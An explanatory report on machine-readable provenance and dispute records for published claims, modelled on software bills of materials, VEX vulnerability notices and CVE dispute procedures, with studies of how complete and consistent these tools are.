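# Machine-readable provenance and dispute status for published claims, on the model of the software bill of materials

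## What it means to attach provenance and dispute status to a claim

A claim record is a proposed machine-readable file that would accompany a published claim and show where the claim came from, who has checked it and who disputes it. A claim here is a statement that can be true or false, as published in a particular place. The idea comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a program so that when somebody finds a flaw in one, people can trace every product that contains it. Similarly, when a dataset or a study turns out to be wrong, claim records would let people and machines trace the published claims that rest on it.

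### An invented example

Suppose a local newspaper reports that new bus lanes have cut journey times by 18%. The reporter took the figure from a city council report and linked to it. The council's analysts took it from a dataset of bus travel times, recorded by roadside sensors before and after the lanes opened. Five months later, an engineer discovers that a software update, installed the week the lanes opened, had made the sensors discard any trip longer than forty minutes. The "after" figures therefore left out the slowest journeys, and some, perhaps all, of the 18% comes from the fault. The engineer posts a correction on the sensor team's data page, but the council report and the article remain unchanged.

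Readers who find the article a year later can follow the link to the report, if it still works, and find the name of the dataset in an appendix. They cannot learn from the article that the dataset now has a correction, whether anyone outside the council ever checked the figure, or whether anyone disputes it. The engineer knows about the fault, but she cannot warn the people who used her data because she has no list of the reports, articles and speeches that rely on it. An AI consumer, meaning an AI system that takes in published claims and repeats or acts on them, has the same text as the human readers and may pass the 18% on to people who never see the article.

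In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted an economics preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, about AI in a company's research laboratory. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper credited AI with 44% more new materials and 39% more patents. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the US Congress's research service among those that cited it. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked arXiv, the server that hosted the preprint, to mark the paper as withdrawn. As MIT understood the server's rules, only the author could request a withdrawal, and the author had not done so. Privacy law also kept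 MIT from publishing the outcome of its internal review. The public could therefore learn who had challenged the paper and what they had concluded, but not what evidence they had. Someone who read the 44% figure in an older news story had no particular reason to look for MIT's statement.

Newsrooms are badly placed to learn that a journal has retracted, or formally withdrawn, a paper they covered. Malgorzata Iwaniec-Thompson of the University of Sheffield, whose team interviewed journalists in Britain and Finland, described the obstacles in Retraction Watch's *Why don’t journalists circle back to cover retractions?* (2026). Journalists learn of retractions by luck, from social media or through informal contacts. Some have as little as 15 minutes to verify a story, and nobody pays freelancers to revisit old ones. Many of the journalists interviewed wanted software that would monitor the papers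 they had cited and alert them to retractions.

AI models also tend to miss retractions when they work from the text alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked whether the journal had retracted each one. The models answered no for between 82% and 88% of them, often explaining that the text gave no sign of a retraction. Thelwall's comparison set of ordinary articles accidentally included three whose titles began with the word "RETRACTED:", and when given the full text of those, the models answered correctly eight times out of nine. That is a very small sample, and a model with web search can look a retraction up, but the models mostly identified the status when it was written in the text. Chatbots in ordinary use have also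 relied on withdrawn work. In an older test cited in *Dead Science Walking* (2026), ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

### Provenance, verification status and dispute status

Provenance is the record of where something came from, who made it and what they did to it. People use it to judge quality, reliability and trustworthiness, according to *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C. The provenance of the bus-lane claim runs from the article to the council report, then to the dataset, and then to the sensors and the people who run them. Verification status records the result of a check of the claim and the checker's name. Dispute status records that somebody challenges the claim, who they are, their grounds and the outcome so far.

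These can vary independently. After the engineer's discovery, the provenance of the 18% is still correct, because the newspaper did take it from the report and the analysts did compute it from that dataset. But the number is wrong, or at least nobody has good grounds for it. The reverse also happens. If the sensors had worked and the figure were right, but the reporter had linked to the previous year's report by mistake, a true claim would have false provenance.

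Errors of that second kind are hard for software to catch. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents and tests whether software can tell which ones came from the stated source. The simplest checker accepted a number if the same value appeared anywhere in the source material. It accepted nearly every correctly sourced number, but also 87% to 95% of those with a wrong source or none. A figure like 18% appears in many documents. A stricter method made far fewer false acceptances but rejected many correctly sourced numbers.

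A correct link does not show that the source supports the claim. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026), which proposes a format for records of AI answers, separates the presence of a source from the support it gives. If the council had found the 18% only on two routes during the morning rush, the article would cite a real report for something the council never found.

An accurate verification status can still mislead. A fact-checker might find that the figures in the article match the council report and record the claim as verified. She has checked only that the newspaper copied the figures correctly, but most readers will take her to mean that the buses got faster. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a study of how organisations record decisions on unsettled questions, describes the same kind of misreading in other settings, where people read "accepted" as "true"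 and "released" as "cleared for any use". He argues that a usable record must show its reader what the status may and may not support. An empty field is also ambiguous, since it could mean that nobody has checked the claim or that somebody tried and could not decide. Ozturk and Aydiner's format deals with this by requiring an explicit "unavailable" with a reason attached, instead of a zero or a default score.

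How many disputes a claim attracts depends on who is paying attention and who has something to lose, as well as on whether the claim is wrong. If the sensors in the story had worked, the taxi drivers' association, whose members have lost road space, might still have challenged the 18% on the day the article appeared. The bus company might later have compared the figure with the satellite-positioning logs from its own vehicles and found that it held. An entry could then accurately state that the association disputed the claim, on what grounds, and that the logs did not support the challenge, even though the claim was true all along. In the original story, nobody disputed the claim during the five months when it rested on bad data.

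*Design Sketches* (2025), an outline of tools for judging what to trust by the research organisation Forethought, treats citations and provenance as largely objective and assessments of credibility as subjective. That is broadly right, and it is a reason for the record to name whoever disputes a claim. Anyone can confirm a statement such as "The taxi drivers' association disputes this figure", including people who think the association is wrong. The label "contested" on its own is a judgement, and readers can't tell who made it.

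### The technical parts

Metadata is data about other data. Provenance is one kind of metadata, and the size of an image file is another. One way to attach metadata to a web page is markup, which consists of labels the publisher writes into the page's code. Software can read these labels even if the browser does not display them. A newspaper could use markup to label the 18% as a claim and to name the report it came from.

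For software to interpret such labels, publishers have to agree on them. A schema sets out that agreement by listing the fields a record may or must contain and the kind of value that goes in each. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for digital university certificates, in which the university field is required and must hold a web address. A program can test a record against its schema instantly, but the test covers only form. Brandes made 164 copies of three sample records, introduced a single fault into each copy, and ran them through a schema check. The check rejected every copy that lacked a required field and passed all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule applied to it and the route for challenging the decision were all blank.

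Schemas also matter because software cannot look up information that a schema has no field for. The European Union keeps a public database in which online platforms file their reasons for restricting posts and accounts. Brandes compared its schema with ten questions that he thinks any record of a decision should answer, and found that it has no field for four of them, including how to challenge the decision.

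A hash is a short, fixed-length string of characters that a program computes from a file. NIST, the US standards agency, requires that it be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output for any hash function it approves. If the council's analysts publish the hash of the sensor file they used, anyone can download the file, compute its hash and compare the two. Changing a single digit in the file changes the hash. Once the engineer issues corrected data, the mismatch shows that the 18% figure came from a different file, but not which file is better.

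A digital signature shows who signed a record. The signer produces it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to Chen, Moody and colleagues in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, a signature detects unauthorised changes, authenticates the signer, and gives the recipient evidence to show a third party if the signer later denies having signed. It does not show that the signed content is true. If the council signed its report, the signature would be as valid after the sensor fault was discovered as before. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a standard for signed digital statements such as degrees and licences, states that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". C2PA (2025), the coalition behind a standard for signed records of how media files came about, likewise does not judge whether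 the provenance in those records is true.

Changing a signed file breaks its signature, so any dispute that arises after signing has to be recorded outside the file. Bernstein and colleagues describe a separate status list for digital certificates, which software consults each time it checks whether a certificate has been suspended or revoked. A claim record would need a similar list, and somebody would have to maintain it. Also, the issuer normally revokes a certificate, whereas a dispute usually comes from an outsider whose objections the publisher would not welcome.

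All of this depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "the report" or "the article". A unique identifier refers to only one thing, and deciding what counts as one thing is hard when documents change. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) works through a case much like the bus lanes. A newspaper prints a crime chart, and a blogger spots an error in it. She uses the provenance to trace the chart to the company that drew it, and then to a government dataset with one area's figures missing. The agency issues a revised dataset and the company draws a new chart. Each version of the dataset, the chart and the article gets its own identifier, and the article also has a general one covering all its versions. Anyone who quotes the article can then state which version they quoted.

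Without that care, a record can consist entirely of genuine parts and still mislead. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that somebody rewrites after an editor has approved it. The evidence and the approval are authentic, but they belong to the earlier version, so the new wording appears to have backing it never received. In the bus-lane case, this would happen if an edit deleted "on two routes" from the headline after the fact-checker had finished.

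Linking the identifiers with arrows that mean "rests on" produces a dependency graph. In the bus-lane graph, arrows lead from the article to the report and from the report to the dataset. Readers follow them forwards to see what a claim rests on. The engineer needs to follow them backwards, from her dataset to everything built on it. She can do that only if someone has gathered many publishers' records in one place, because her own files don't mention the newspaper. The graph will also have gaps. In the W3C example, the newspaper leaves out its editorial process and the chart company does not name its software. A reader who sees no entry cannot tell whether there was nothing to record or nobody recorded it. A fault in the dataset also does not necessarily invalidate everything built on it. An article that cites the same dataset only for the number of sensors in the city, for example, needs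 no correction.

### Systems that do part of the job

Parts of such a record already exist in separate fields. Software has the SBOM, along with notices stating whether a known flaw affects a particular product. C2PA's standard covers the provenance of photographs, video and other media. Fact-checkers use ClaimReview markup to publish their verdicts in a form that search engines can read, and volunteers write short corrections, called Community Notes, under posts on the social network X. Science has retraction notices and nanopublications, which are single findings published as data with their provenance. The proposals for a general claim record borrow from all of these. How far each can serve as a model depends on who adopts it and why, how people game it, and what an AI system can use from it.

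## The software bill of materials

Programmers build most software from libraries, ready-made code that other people maintain, and those libraries use further libraries. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025), a review of 40 studies, cites an estimate that 85% to 97% of commercial software products rely on open-source code. When somebody finds a security flaw in a library, the hospitals and banks that run it inside larger programs may not know they have it unless they can search a software bill of materials (SBOM). The current baseline for what an SBOM should contain is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations. It defines an SBOM as "a nested inventory".

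### A small nested example

Suppose a clinic buys an invented appointment program called BookingDesk. The program uses one library to print reports and another to keep logs, and the report library uses a third to compress files. In simplified form, the SBOM would look like this:

| Component | Version | Producer | Needed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookingDesk | 3.1 | Northgate Software | (the product itself) |
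| ReportKit | 2.4 | Hallam Tools | BookingDesk |
| LogWriter | 5.2 | Hallam Tools | BookingDesk |
| ZipLib | 1.0.8 | a volunteer project | ReportKit |

ReportKit and LogWriter are top-level dependencies, because BookingDesk uses them directly. ZipLib is a transitive dependency, which BookingDesk has only because ReportKit needs it.

Suppose the ZipLib volunteers announce a flaw in every version before 1.0.9. The clinic's IT staff have never heard of ZipLib, but they keep SBOMs for all forty of their programs and search them for the name. They find it in the SBOM for BookingDesk but not in the one for the payroll program, so they leave payroll alone. The last column shows how the repair will reach the clinic. Hallam has to put the new ZipLib into ReportKit, and then Northgate has to put the new ReportKit into BookingDesk. Until then the clinic can switch off printed reports. Northgate might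 also send a VEX notice stating whether the flaw affects BookingDesk.

SBOMs are machine-readable files, almost always in one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes part of an SBOM for an open-source project called deepface. One entry gives a component's name (facenet-pytorch), author, version (2.5.3), licence (MIT) and identifier ("pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3"). The identifier combines the name and version with the public repository that holds the package, so a program can look up the component in a database of known flaws.

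Researchers discuss tracking flaws more than any other use of SBOMs, in 45% of the studies that O'Donoghue and colleagues reviewed, but far fewer people seem to use SBOMs this way. In one survey they cite, 31 of 138 practitioners actively used SBOMs, 20 of them every week.

### The 2026 Minimum Elements

The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published the first baseline in July 2021, with seven data fields. The version that CISA and its partners published on 29 July 2026 has 17.

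| | Carried over from 2021 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| About the SBOM itself | author, timestamp | author's signature, SBOM version, generation context, name and version of the tool, name and version of the data format |
| About each component | producer (formerly "supplier"), name, version, identifiers, dependency relationship | hash value, hash algorithm, licence |

Most of the additions describe the SBOM and not the software. In effect, the inventory now has a provenance record of its own.

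The new text distinguishes a component's producer, who made it, from the SBOM's author, who ran the tool that generated the list. If Northgate supplies no SBOM and the clinic scans BookingDesk itself, the clinic is the author and Northgate is still the producer. This matters to a reader because Northgate can see its own source code, while the clinic has only the finished program. The 2021 text asked for a "supplier" instead of a producer, and CISA found that people disagreed about whether this included distributors. If nobody can tell who made a component, the author should mark its provenance as unknown.

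The author should now sign the SBOM digitally. The generation context records whether the author made the list before, during or after the build, the step that turns source code into a program that runs. A list made from source code can differ from one that a scanner made from the finished product, and a reader who knows which kind she has can judge what it may have missed.

If a required value is missing, the author should state whether she doesn't know it or is withholding it. The 2021 text put both cases in one category, "known unknowns". The two cases call for different responses, because a recipient can press an author who is withholding a value but gains little by pressing one who doesn't know it. CISA adds that a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential component data.

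The most ambitious change is that an SBOM should now list every component, including transitive dependencies, or link to other SBOMs that the recipient can open. Under the 2021 baseline, an SBOM needed to list only top-level dependencies, which in the example would be ReportKit and LogWriter. CISA's reason for the change is that when a new flaw is found in a component that the SBOM does not list, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. The clinic's staff used this reasoning, called absence inference, for the payroll program. It is sound only if the payroll SBOM is complete.

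Each new version or update of a program should come with a new SBOM, and authors should correct errors promptly. Online services may change many times a day, and CISA concedes that a new SBOM for each change could overwhelm both the company that makes the software and the one that runs it.

AI systems have parts that a list of libraries doesn't describe, such as training data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) therefore published minimum elements for AI systems in May 2026 to supplement the general ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* counts seven clusters of elements, and according to TechInformed they cover models, datasets and infrastructure as well as the system as a whole. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

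### Why anyone produces them

An SBOM takes time to produce, and it shows customers which flawed libraries a product contains. Companies also worry about exposing proprietary information. Buyers get most of the benefit, so governments, as large buyers or as regulators, have applied much of the pressure to produce SBOMs.

In the United States, an executive order of May 2021 mandated SBOMs in federal software procurement, according to Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Compliance*. Two later memoranda from the White House budget office required agencies to obtain statements from software producers about their secure development practices, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains. The budget office withdrew both on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the old policy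 "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. They "may also choose" to require by contract that a producer supply a current SBOM on request, but Vought's memorandum sets no government-wide SBOM requirement.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The Act came into force on 10 December 2024, and its first major deadline fell on 11 September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cyber Resilience Act marks major shift in EU cybersecurity compliance*. Most of the obligations apply from 11 December 2027, according to Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), and the SBOM requirement is among them.

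The European duty is narrower than the 2026 baseline in two ways. *No Edges, No Verdict* (Zięba-Kozarzewski, 2026) points out that the SBOM has to cover at least the top-level dependencies. Northgate could therefore comply with a list that leaves out ZipLib. Manufacturers also don't have to publish their SBOMs, so the Act gives the ZipLib volunteers no way to find out which products contain their code, which leaves them in much the same position as the engineer with the faulty bus data.

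The Minimum Elements describe what a buyer can reasonably ask for. They "do not create new requirements", so they bind a producer only if a contract or a law refers to them.

### How complete SBOMs are in practice

Several studies published in 2026 examined large numbers of SBOMs that developers had placed in public code repositories or that the researchers had generated from public projects. None examined the SBOMs that commercial vendors send to customers, which could be better or worse.

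Two tools that scan the same project often produce very different lists. Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM generators on 3,287 popular GitHub projects in C or C++, Java and Python in October 2024, and again with newer versions of the tools in October 2025, producing 55,444 SBOMs. For each pair of tools, they divided the number of packages that appeared in both lists by the length of the longer list. The average agreement in the first round was 7.84% for C and C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. A year later all three figures were slightly lower.

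Most of the tools agree with each other more than those averages suggest. One of the six, ScanCode, matched almost nothing that the others found, which lowered the average for every pair that included it. The best pair agreed on 64% of packages in Java projects. But an organisation that sticks to one tool can still get inconsistent results when it updates, because the 2025 version of a tool agreed with the 2024 version on only about half the packages, on average.

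To find out which of the conflicting lists was right, Wang's team compiled its own inventory of the packages used by 100 small Python projects. The team drew on the projects' metadata files and the import statements in their code, and two people checked every entry. The inventory contained 660 packages. The best tool found 58.5% of them and produced a usable SBOM for only 36 of the 100 projects. Every tool gave the correct licence for less than 20% of the packages it identified. These results were partly due to the projects themselves, which specified no version for 74% of the packages they used.

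In its 2026 changes, CISA dropped an older provision for tolerating mistakes, reasoning that better tools now let recipients expect accurate data. Wang's results give little support to that claim, at least for free tools on public code.

In *Mind the Gap* (September 2026), Prado, Boinot and colleagues looked for the causes of the disagreement. They chose 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects because both languages use lockfiles, in which the installation software records the exact version of every library it fetches. The lockfiles gave them an independent list to compare each SBOM with. The table shows the average share of the lockfile's packages that each tool listed.

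| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

Much of the JavaScript gap arises because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, the libraries that programmers use to build or test a program. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 of the libraries needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 development ones. That list might be better for the clinic, because test tools don't run on its computers, but it would be worse for Northgate, since attackers also target the tools that programmers use. Prado and colleagues want each component's scope (whether it is needed to run the program or only to develop it) recorded, so that readers can filter the list themselves. SPDX and CycloneDX specify how to describe a listed dependency, but not precisely which dependencies to list.

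Other gaps were errors, or at least hard to defend. Syft applied its exclusion to some kinds of JavaScript lockfile but not others. Trivy sometimes removed a development library but kept one of that library's dependencies, attaching it to the top of the graph as if the program used it directly. cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples". When the researchers deleted the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM.

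GitHub's own generator leaves out everything beneath a library that has no version number. If BookingDesk's developers had not specified a version of ReportKit, GitHub's SBOM would list ReportKit and omit ZipLib. Bhuiyan and colleagues found this gap in SBOMs they requested from GitHub for 10,000 projects, 1,000 in each of ten languages. It is harder to notice because every transitive dependency in these files had a version number, which made the files look thorough. Missing versions are common in some languages. Only 29.9% of the Python projects and 41.4% of the Java projects had a version number for every top-level dependency.

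An SBOM can also list every component without showing how they connect. Zięba-Kozarzewski analysed 78,612 SBOM files that developers had saved in public code collections, and software could read 77,092 of them. The block that records dependency relationships was missing from 52.9% of the readable files, although it has been a minimum element since 2021. Another 8.8% had the block, but most of their components had no connection to any other. Nearly half of the collection came from a single automated run in 2022, and without those files the share with no block falls to 42.3%. That share varied little with the file format and far more with the tool that wrote the file, since some tools always left the block out and others almost never did.

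For the same field, Bhuiyan and colleagues reported 100%, meaning that every GitHub SBOM gave relationships for all the components it listed. The two results are compatible because the studies sampled different files. Bhuiyan's team used GitHub's service to generate new files for the most popular active projects with at least five contributors each. Zięba-Kozarzewski collected files that developers had saved, from any tool and of any age. Seventeen of his files came from the same GitHub service, and 16 of those had the block. The 100% also covers only listed components, not the libraries that GitHub's generator leaves out.

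In 4,855 of Zięba-Kozarzewski's files, the relationship block was present but yielded no connections. He points out that an empty block passes a compliance check while conveying nothing, which is close to Vought's complaint about the old federal policy. The supplier field was the worst case. None of the 10,000 GitHub files named a supplier, so none fully met even the 2021 baseline. The three tools that Prado and colleagues tested never filled in the field either.

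### What a missing entry can show

An incomplete SBOM is still useful when a search finds a match. If ZipLib 1.0.8 is on the list, the clinic has good reason to look into it, whatever else the list lacks. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. The payroll program may not contain ZipLib, or its producer may have listed only top-level dependencies, run a tool that needs a lockfile on a project without one, or left out a version number higher up the dependency tree.

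ZipLib could be on the list under another name. JavaScript developers can give a library an alias. Prado and colleagues found a project that used the name "react-dom" for a different package, "@hot-loader/react-dom". Two of the three tools recorded the alias and the third recorded the real name, so a search for either name would miss the package in some of the SBOMs.

Software can draw the same kind of conclusion from a missing connection. Security teams with more alerts than they can handle can rank the alerts by whether the program can reach the flawed component through the dependency graph. The ranking system that Zięba-Kozarzewski studied sets a flaw's score to zero if the graph shows no path to the component. When the SBOM has few or no connections, this rule discards nearly every component. He calculated the rule's effect on the public files that the system could process. In 55% of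 them, the graph was too sparse to show that a component was unreachable, and in the median file of that group the rule would discard 96.4% of the components. Across 1,901 files, the discarded components contained 29 different flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

He also tried the rule on 18 SBOMs in a working system, after removing the flag that marks a flaw as known to be exploited. The rule suppressed 5 of 14 such flaws, including Log4Shell, the notorious 2021 flaw in a Java logging library. All five were in a single, deliberately vulnerable application, so he presents the test as an illustration of the mechanism and not as an error rate. He fixes the problem by having the software treat a missing path as "unknown" when the graph is too sparse, which restored all five.

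CycloneDX has a field where authors can tell readers how complete the list is. Only 59 of the 61,691 CycloneDX files in his collection used it, and 54 of those marked the completeness of at least part of the list as unknown.

The 2026 Minimum Elements include no test for missing components. If Northgate leaves ZipLib out, BookingDesk's SBOM can still have a valid signature, a correct hash and something in all 17 fields. CISA places checks of accuracy, coverage and completeness outside the scope of the Minimum Elements. It suggests that recipients look for unlisted components in open-source repositories or with binary analysis tools, which examine the finished program. A second scan may well find something the first one missed, but the tools' results differ so much that finding nothing is weak reassurance. Prado and colleagues had a better yardstick in lockfiles, but they also had the source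 code, which a clinic that buys a finished program usually doesn't. SBOM authors must mark missing information as unknown, but they can only mark the gaps they know about. A developer who downloads GitHub's SBOM for her project sees a version number beside every transitive dependency and has no obvious reason to suspect that others are missing.

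## Status notices for software flaws

When the clinic's staff find ZipLib 1.0.8 in the SBOM for BookingDesk, they learn that the program contains a flawed component, but not whether the flaw puts the clinic at risk. Suppose the flaw is in the function that opens compressed files. ReportKit uses ZipLib only to create them, so the flawed code is installed on the clinic's computers but never runs, and the clinic could keep printing reports.

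Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, did not affect programs that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers, according to CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022). Such false alarms, in which a program includes flawed code but is unaffected, seem to be common. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) collected 75 cases in which an open-source project faced a known flaw in other people's code, and security experts judged that 53 of the projects were unaffected. The cases all came from proposed code changes that mentioned a flaw, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

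A VEX notice adds a status for each pair of product and flaw. In PortSwigger's *SBOM turns on flashing lights on the dashboard*, Justin Murphy of CISA describes VEX as a way to work out which lights to turn off.

### The four statuses and a worked notice

Each statement in a notice covers one flaw in one or more products and gives one of the four statuses allowed by CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023).

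| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Affected | The flaw affects the product | What users should do about it |
| Not affected | Users need do nothing | A reason |
| Fixed | This version contains a repair | Nothing |
| Under investigation | The author does not know yet | Nothing, but an update should follow |

Northgate's notice about BookingDesk might look like this, somewhat simplified. The flaw has a number from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, where numbers beginning CVE-1900 are reserved for examples.

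| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Notice and version | Northgate/2026-014, version 2 |
| Author | Northgate Software |
| First issued | 3 November 2026 |
| Last updated | 5 November 2026 |
| Product | BookingDesk 3.1 |
| Component | ZipLib 1.0.8 |
| Flaw | CVE-1900-0417: opening a malicious compressed file lets an attacker run code |
| Status | not_affected |
| Justification | vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path |
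| Explanation | BookingDesk creates compressed files but never opens them |

Version 1, two days earlier, had the status "under investigation". The author must be a person or an organisation. If Northgate used a tool to write the notice, the tool's name goes in a separate field, and Northgate remains responsible for the content.

The justification is a machine-readable code. An author who leaves it out must explain the "not affected" status in words. There are five codes, and most of the examples below come from CISA.

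| Justification | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| component_not_present | The product does not contain the component | A program with no Java code cannot have the flaw in Log4j, a Java library |
| vulnerable_code_not_present | The component is there without the flawed code | The build process removed the flawed function |
| vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path | The flawed code is there but never runs | BookingDesk and ZipLib |
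| vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary | The code runs, but an attacker cannot influence it | A logging function that runs only when hardware fails |
| inline_mitigations_already_exist | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | A device with a firewall that its user cannot switch off |

The first two are fairly easy to check, because they concern what the product contains. Alrich (2023), who took part in the working group that drafted CISA's VEX documents, objects that the other three require the author to prove a negative. Northgate would have to show that no sequence of events makes BookingDesk open a compressed file. CISA warns that an attacker may be able to divert a program from its normal path. Attackers often combine several flaws, but notices cover known flaws one at a time. The discovery of a second flaw could therefore make an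 honest "not affected" wrong.

A status also doesn't pass automatically from a component to the products that use it. Hallam could correctly declare ReportKit unaffected while Northgate's own code called ZipLib in another way. CISA therefore advises a separate assessment at each step of the supply chain, although a product can sometimes inherit a status when the flawed code is absent.

### Who issues a notice, and who believes it

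Anyone can issue a status notice. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) mentions suppliers, researchers, auditors and regulators, among others. Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* describes notices the company issues about its own software packages.

Northgate can read BookingDesk's source code, so it is well placed to judge whether the flawed function ever runs. It also has the most to gain from a "not affected" status, which spares it a repair and a new release and may spare it many worried calls from customers. CISA considers it reasonable to treat suppliers as authoritative about their own products, but VEX does not require anyone to do so. The clinic has to decide whether to believe the notice, even if Northgate signs it.

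Suppose an outside researcher finds that a specially written appointment request does make BookingDesk open a compressed file. She can issue her own notice with the status "affected". VEX has no "disputed" status and no procedure for settling the conflict, so if the clinic saw her notice, it would have two that contradict each other. CISA observes that a researcher's notice may differ from the supplier's because researchers and suppliers have different access to the software. This difference in access is a reason to read both justifications, but it doesn't favour either side in general.

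Many open-source projects lack the resources to write and update notices, so often none exists. For *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025), Fucci, Romano and colleagues offered ready-made VEX files to 40 open-source Java projects that already published SBOMs. Two projects accepted the file, ten rejected it, and 28 had not reviewed it after 60 days. Maintainers who commented worried that the file would go out of date and misrepresent their project's security, and wanted software to update it automatically. VEX has no default status, so the clinic can't conclude anything from a missing notice.

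### Disputed records in the CVE catalogue

The CVE Program's procedure for disagreements is the closest thing in software to a recorded dispute. The program authorises organisations, many of them suppliers, to assign CVE numbers and publish a record of each flaw. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the authorised organisation closest to the product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to decide whether a reported flaw should have a number. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides. If the reported flaw is not yet public and the supplier says it does not exist, the person who reported it has to open a dispute.

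People who report flaws have interests too. A maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, who posts as bagder, described a reporter who escalated a dispute after the curl team refused to assign a CVE number. Another developer replied that "everyone wants a CVE on their CV!" But suppliers don't always prevail. In one case described in CVE Board minutes, another authorised organisation took up a researcher's report against a vendor and eventually published the record itself.

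Under the CVE Program's (2022) procedure, a dispute started with a written case to the organisation responsible for the record. That organisation had three working days to acknowledge the case and normally five more to decide. If it rejected the case, or changed the record in a way that did not satisfy the disputing party, the dispute could go to the Root, then to a top-level Root, and then to a Council of Roots, whose decisions were final. If a dispute succeeded but the organisation still would not change its record, a "CNA of last resort" added a "disputed" tag and the reasons. The CNA of last resort could also publish a new record with the tag attached when people agreed that a bug existed but not that it was a security flaw. The CVE Board approved a revised policy in July 2025, aimed at greater clarity and transparency, according to an announcement reposted by patchcontrol (2025).

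Whoever applies the tag today must put an explanation in the record, and members of the CVE Program must show both the tag and the explanation when they display the record. Art (2017) proposed on a CVE mailing list that the record include the reason for the dispute, its date and the name of whoever disputed the flaw. His example was a named person disputing a flaw because it caused only a crash, with no evidence of a security impact. The 2026 rules require the reason but not the name, so a reader may not learn whether the objection comes from the vendor or from somebody independent.

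A disputed record remains published, unlike a rejected one. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found that about 85% of the records disputed after publication still had the tag, and that only 18 had been rejected. Few records are tagged as disputed. For 2024, runZero counted 105 out of 38,912. Members of the CVE Board have debated what to do about permanent disputes. Some suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final ruling. Others preferred to show both sides on the record and let users judge.

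### How far automated tools agree

Most organisations have too many components to assess each flaw by hand, so they rely on scanners, which look up every component in databases of known flaws. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven scanners that produce VEX reports on 48 containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. One scanner, Vexy, reported 191 flaws in total, while DepScan reported 18,680.

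To compare the lists themselves, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one tool reports flaws 1, 2 and 3 and another reports 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two flaws out of five, and the index is 0.4. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Trivy and Grype had the highest score of any pair in the study, 0.694. The next highest was 0.379, and no flaw appeared on all seven lists.

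Agreement stayed low even when the tools read the same SBOM, so incomplete SBOMs could not fully explain the mismatch. When Trivy and Grype both read an SBOM that Trivy had made, their agreement score was only 0.101. Naming differences explained some of the mismatch, since databases can give the same flaw different identifiers. Counting only flaws with CVE numbers raised the best score to 0.76.

The choice of database was the strongest factor. Pairs of tools that consulted more of the same databases produced more similar lists, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests that much of the disagreement starts in the databases, but does not prove it, because the researchers compared only the databases' names and tools that share databases may resemble each other in other ways.

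The study had no list of correct answers, so it can't show which tool was right. It also mainly measured disagreement about which flaws to list, a step that comes before judging their status. Two of the tools, OSV and Vexy, did not output a status, although VEX requires one. The other five differed widely in how often they used the status "affected". On 32 randomly chosen containers, Docker Scout marked 1,266 flaws as affecting the product and Trivy marked 7,767.

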